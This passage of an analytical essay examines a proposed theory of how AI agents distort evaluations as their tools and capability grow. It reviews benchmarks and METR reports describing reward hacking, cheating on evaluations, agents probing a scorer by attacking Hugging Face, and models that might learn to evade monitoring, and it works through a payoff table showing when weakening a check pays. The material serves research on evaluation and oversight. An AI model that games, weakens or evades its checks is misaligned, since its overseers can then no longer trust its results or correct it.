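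In the first loss column, each measured dimension gets four times the effort of an unmeasured one, but at 500 tools there are too few measured dimensions to divert much effort. In the second column, the reward puts more weight on each check as coverage falls, and the loss does grow as Wang and Huang claim. Algorithms that rescale rewards, such as GRPO, are probably closer to the second case, so the claim may hold in practice. But it needs an assumption about reward strength that the proof leaves out.

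### What the uncovered dimensions are worth

Counting dimensions treats them all as equally important. Suppose instead that interactions between tools account for a fifth of the value, however many tools there are. Checking all the single-tool dimensions then covers the remaining 80%. With 100 tools, this takes 100 checks, which cover only 9% of the dimensions. The other 200 checks can cover a fifth of the interactions, adding 4 percentage points if the interactions matter equally and more if the developer picks the important ones.

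The fixed fifth is also an assumption, and there is little evidence on the real share. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark for agents, found that tools for running commands accounted for 79.8% of tool calls and file tools for another 13.4%, so agents' activity is far more concentrated than the number of tools suggests. But how often a tool is used is a poor measure of its importance, since one mistaken payment can do more harm than many failed file searches.

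*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports that one or two factors cause most failures in conventional software, and that progressively fewer failures involve three or more. If agents fail in the same way, pairs of factors are worth testing, and an axiom that stops at pairs probably misses little.

NIST's testing method also gives reason to doubt that the work grows quadratically, because one test can cover many pairs at once. Five yes-or-no settings form ten pairs with 40 combinations of values, and six well-chosen tests cover all 40. Six tests are also enough for ten settings, which have 180 combinations. NIST explains that the number of tests needed to cover all pairs grows only logarithmically with the number of settings.

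A developer could use such a design to decide which tools to make available in each test. It would be most useful for a held-out monitor, which only has to detect that something is wrong. A reward that credits each interaction separately still needs a way to judge each one. Agents also choose which available tools to use and in what order, so a test may never exercise the pair it was meant to cover.

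In practice, nobody can say what share of an agent's dimensions an evaluation covers. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that there is no widely accepted standard for when agent tests are sufficient, and that developers rely on project-specific judgments. As a shortcut, Nadaf's library multiplies its own distortion score by log₂(2ᵀ/(T+1) + 1) and caps the result at 1. With ten tools (T = 10), the factor is 6.6, so any dimension with an initial score above about 0.15 reaches the cap. The formula includes neither α nor the number of checks, so it doesn't implement Proposition 2, and Nadaf calls it a heuristic.

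### One score for the whole task

A developer who avoids counting by having one judge read everything the agent did and return a single score gets only one dimension of feedback, according to Wang and Huang, so K = 1 and coverage is only 1/N. In their view, the agent can then improve only in the direction that raises the score fastest, and all directions at right angles to it are uncontrolled.

But a single score that matches the principal's objective causes no distortion, because small changes at right angles to it don't matter to the principal either. The loss depends on the angle between the score's direction and the objective's, not on how many numbers the judge returns. Wang and Huang also use the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, to argue that K numbers carry only about K bits. Under that theorem, processing a signal cannot add information about its source,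 but this doesn't limit how much information one number can carry.

Their reply also conflicts with Proposition 2. A rubric with 300 criteria gives the policy a single number too. If a single number always means K = 1, a developer with 300 checks has no more coverage than a developer with one, and the evaluation budget is irrelevant. If K instead counts the dimensions that affect the reward, as the effort model requires, 300 checks can give K = 300, but a single score that responds to every dimension then has K = N.

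A better reason to distrust a single score is that the judge may miss faults in a long record, or never see them. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) argues that success on the whole task does not reliably show that tests have exercised every agent, permitted tool, restricted tool and handover in a system. The medical assistant could send the patient's records to a tool that did not need them, then give perfect advice, and a judge who read only the advice would give it full marks. Perturbation experiments on the agent's full record can test whether the judge notices such faults.

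### Experiments that vary the number of tools

Wang and Huang predict from Proposition 2 that the same model will do worse on dimensions the evaluation omits when it is given more tools. No published experiment seems to have tested this by training agents with different numbers of tools. The closest experiments change the list of tools available to models that are already trained.

*OverAct* (2026) studies over-authorisation, broadly an agent using more access than a request needs. It gave agents the same requests with 4, 6, 12, 24, 36 or 48 tools. Over-authorisation rose up to 24 tools and then levelled off, scoring 1.97 at 24 and 2.00 at 36. The rise fits the prediction, and the plateau is compatible with it because incompleteness cannot exceed 100%. But nobody trained these agents on a reward that covered a shrinking share of their tools, so the rise could simply reflect more opportunities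 to overreach.

Most other experiments measure task success, which is exactly what evaluations usually cover:

- Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GatewayBench*, added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools. Success fell slightly when agents saw the full list and hardly changed when they searched for tools as needed.
- *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) raised the share of spurious alternatives among the offered tools from 0 to 1, and the accuracy of five models stayed flat.
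- In *MCPVerse* (2025), three models improved with a larger set of tools and the rest declined, some of them because of technical limits on how many tools they could accept.
- *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026) cites an earlier stress test in which performance dropped by 7 to 85% with 49 to 741 tools.

The newer results suggest that a long list of tools no longer confuses capable models much. They provide little evidence for or against Proposition 2, partly because Zheng and colleagues excluded task-related tools from the ones they added. The added tools therefore had no useful interactions with the others and created few of the dimensions that the fifth axiom counts.

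Giving an agent its first tools may matter more than adding further ones. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gave two small models identical prompts with and without tools. The models refused in text, but with tools available they often took actions that broke the rules. They could not take such actions without tools, so the experiment's design partly guarantees this difference. The comparison still shows that a safety test based on written refusals can miss how an agent acts.

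### When the agent works on the evaluation itself

So far the evaluation has been fixed, and the agent has only shifted effort towards what the evaluation measures. Wang and Huang call this the Goodhart regime. They conjecture that above some level of capability, B*, an agent enters a Campbell regime, in which it also spends effort on making the evaluation less accurate. Their definition of this regime covers producing outputs that are hard to assess, but not changing the evaluator's code.

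The first part of the conjecture assumes that coverage never increases as agents become more capable, because longer and more intricate work is harder to judge. This could happen without any intent to deceive, but only if evaluators fail to keep up, and developers can use more capable models as judges too. In the second part, the agent can spend m of its budget B on reducing coverage and the remaining B − m on its work. The argument is that returns to work are so high at low B that the agent spends nothing on reducing coverage, but they diminish as B grows, until reducing coverage yields more.

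Wang and Huang acknowledge that they have not proved this. Their argument requires the net benefit of weakening the evaluation to rise steadily with capability, and they verify that condition only in part. A more basic gap is that, in their effort model, losing a measured dimension lowers the agent's own payoff because the agent no longer earns reward on it.

In the earlier example, completeness and honesty each have principal weight 1, reward weight 1 and λ = 0.5. An agent with 100 units of effort gets a payoff of 14.1. If it removed the honesty check, it would get at most 11.2, even if doing so took no effort. The conjecture therefore needs a different payoff, in which the agent still gets credit for a dimension after weakening its check.

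Suppose an agent can spend 20 units of effort to get a fixed score of 10 for honesty, regardless of the true quality on that dimension. The agent then chooses the option with the higher payoff.

| Total effort available | Payoff, check left alone | Payoff, check weakened | Resulting value to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| 25 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 15.0 | 12.0 |
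| 400 | 28.3 | 26.8 | 28.3 |

The threshold is at about 22 units, and the principal gets less than half as much from an agent with 25 units as from one with 21. Wang and Huang call this a capability trap in their second conjecture. But the Campbell regime ends above 200 units, because the agent then earns more by leaving the check alone. The regime lasts only if the undeserved credit grows as fast as what the agent could earn by working, as the conjecture assumes.

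### Evidence from 2026

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) kept the tools fixed and gave 13 models chains of one to seven tasks. The rate of exploits, such as skipping required steps or interfering with the measurement, rose sharply at the fifth step, the first whose result the models could not check themselves. Making the honest solution harder, without adding opportunities to cheat, raised the rate for every model, from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Exploits therefore seem to depend on how difficult the honest work is for the agent, so a more capable agent might cheat less on a given task. This would not fit a simple capability threshold above which agents start to cheat.

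Cheating can also leave evaluators unsure what they have measured. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the estimate depended on how it counted the attempts that involved cheating.

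| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Even the lowest estimate depends on METR having recognised the cheating, so any undetected attempts would have raised it.

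In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The incident is direct evidence that agents can direct substantial effort at the evaluation itself. It is not evidence of a capability threshold, which would require comparing agents of different capability on the same tasks. Many of the agents also had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, so they could earn nothing by working honestly.

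### Robust checks or more checks

If an agent can weaken its evaluation, adding more checks may help little. The formula for a monitor's value includes d, the chance of detecting a problem, which falls towards zero as an agent learns to evade the check. Wang and Huang therefore advise developers who accept the conjecture to prioritize robustness over breadth once an agent approaches the threshold.

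Thaman's results support some investment in robustness without relying on the conjecture. Hardening the test environment, mainly through stricter grading and less access to files, cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The hardening also included extra verification of steps, so the experiment doesn't cleanly compare better checks with more checks. Thaman's automated rules may also miss new kinds of exploit, so the measured rates are lower bounds.

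A developer can also reduce what needs checking by removing tools or permissions that a task doesn't need. Of the prompt-level measures that *OverAct* tested, only a list of permissions reduced over-authorisation without reducing task completion. Such a list works only if someone knows beforehand which permissions the task needs.

The hardest failure to detect is a check that has stopped working, because misconduct it misses looks like good behaviour. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly overt, since OpenAI's monitoring had caught it. METR warns that if future models show much less misconduct, they may have learned to evade detection, and that a conventional evaluation before release could not rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.
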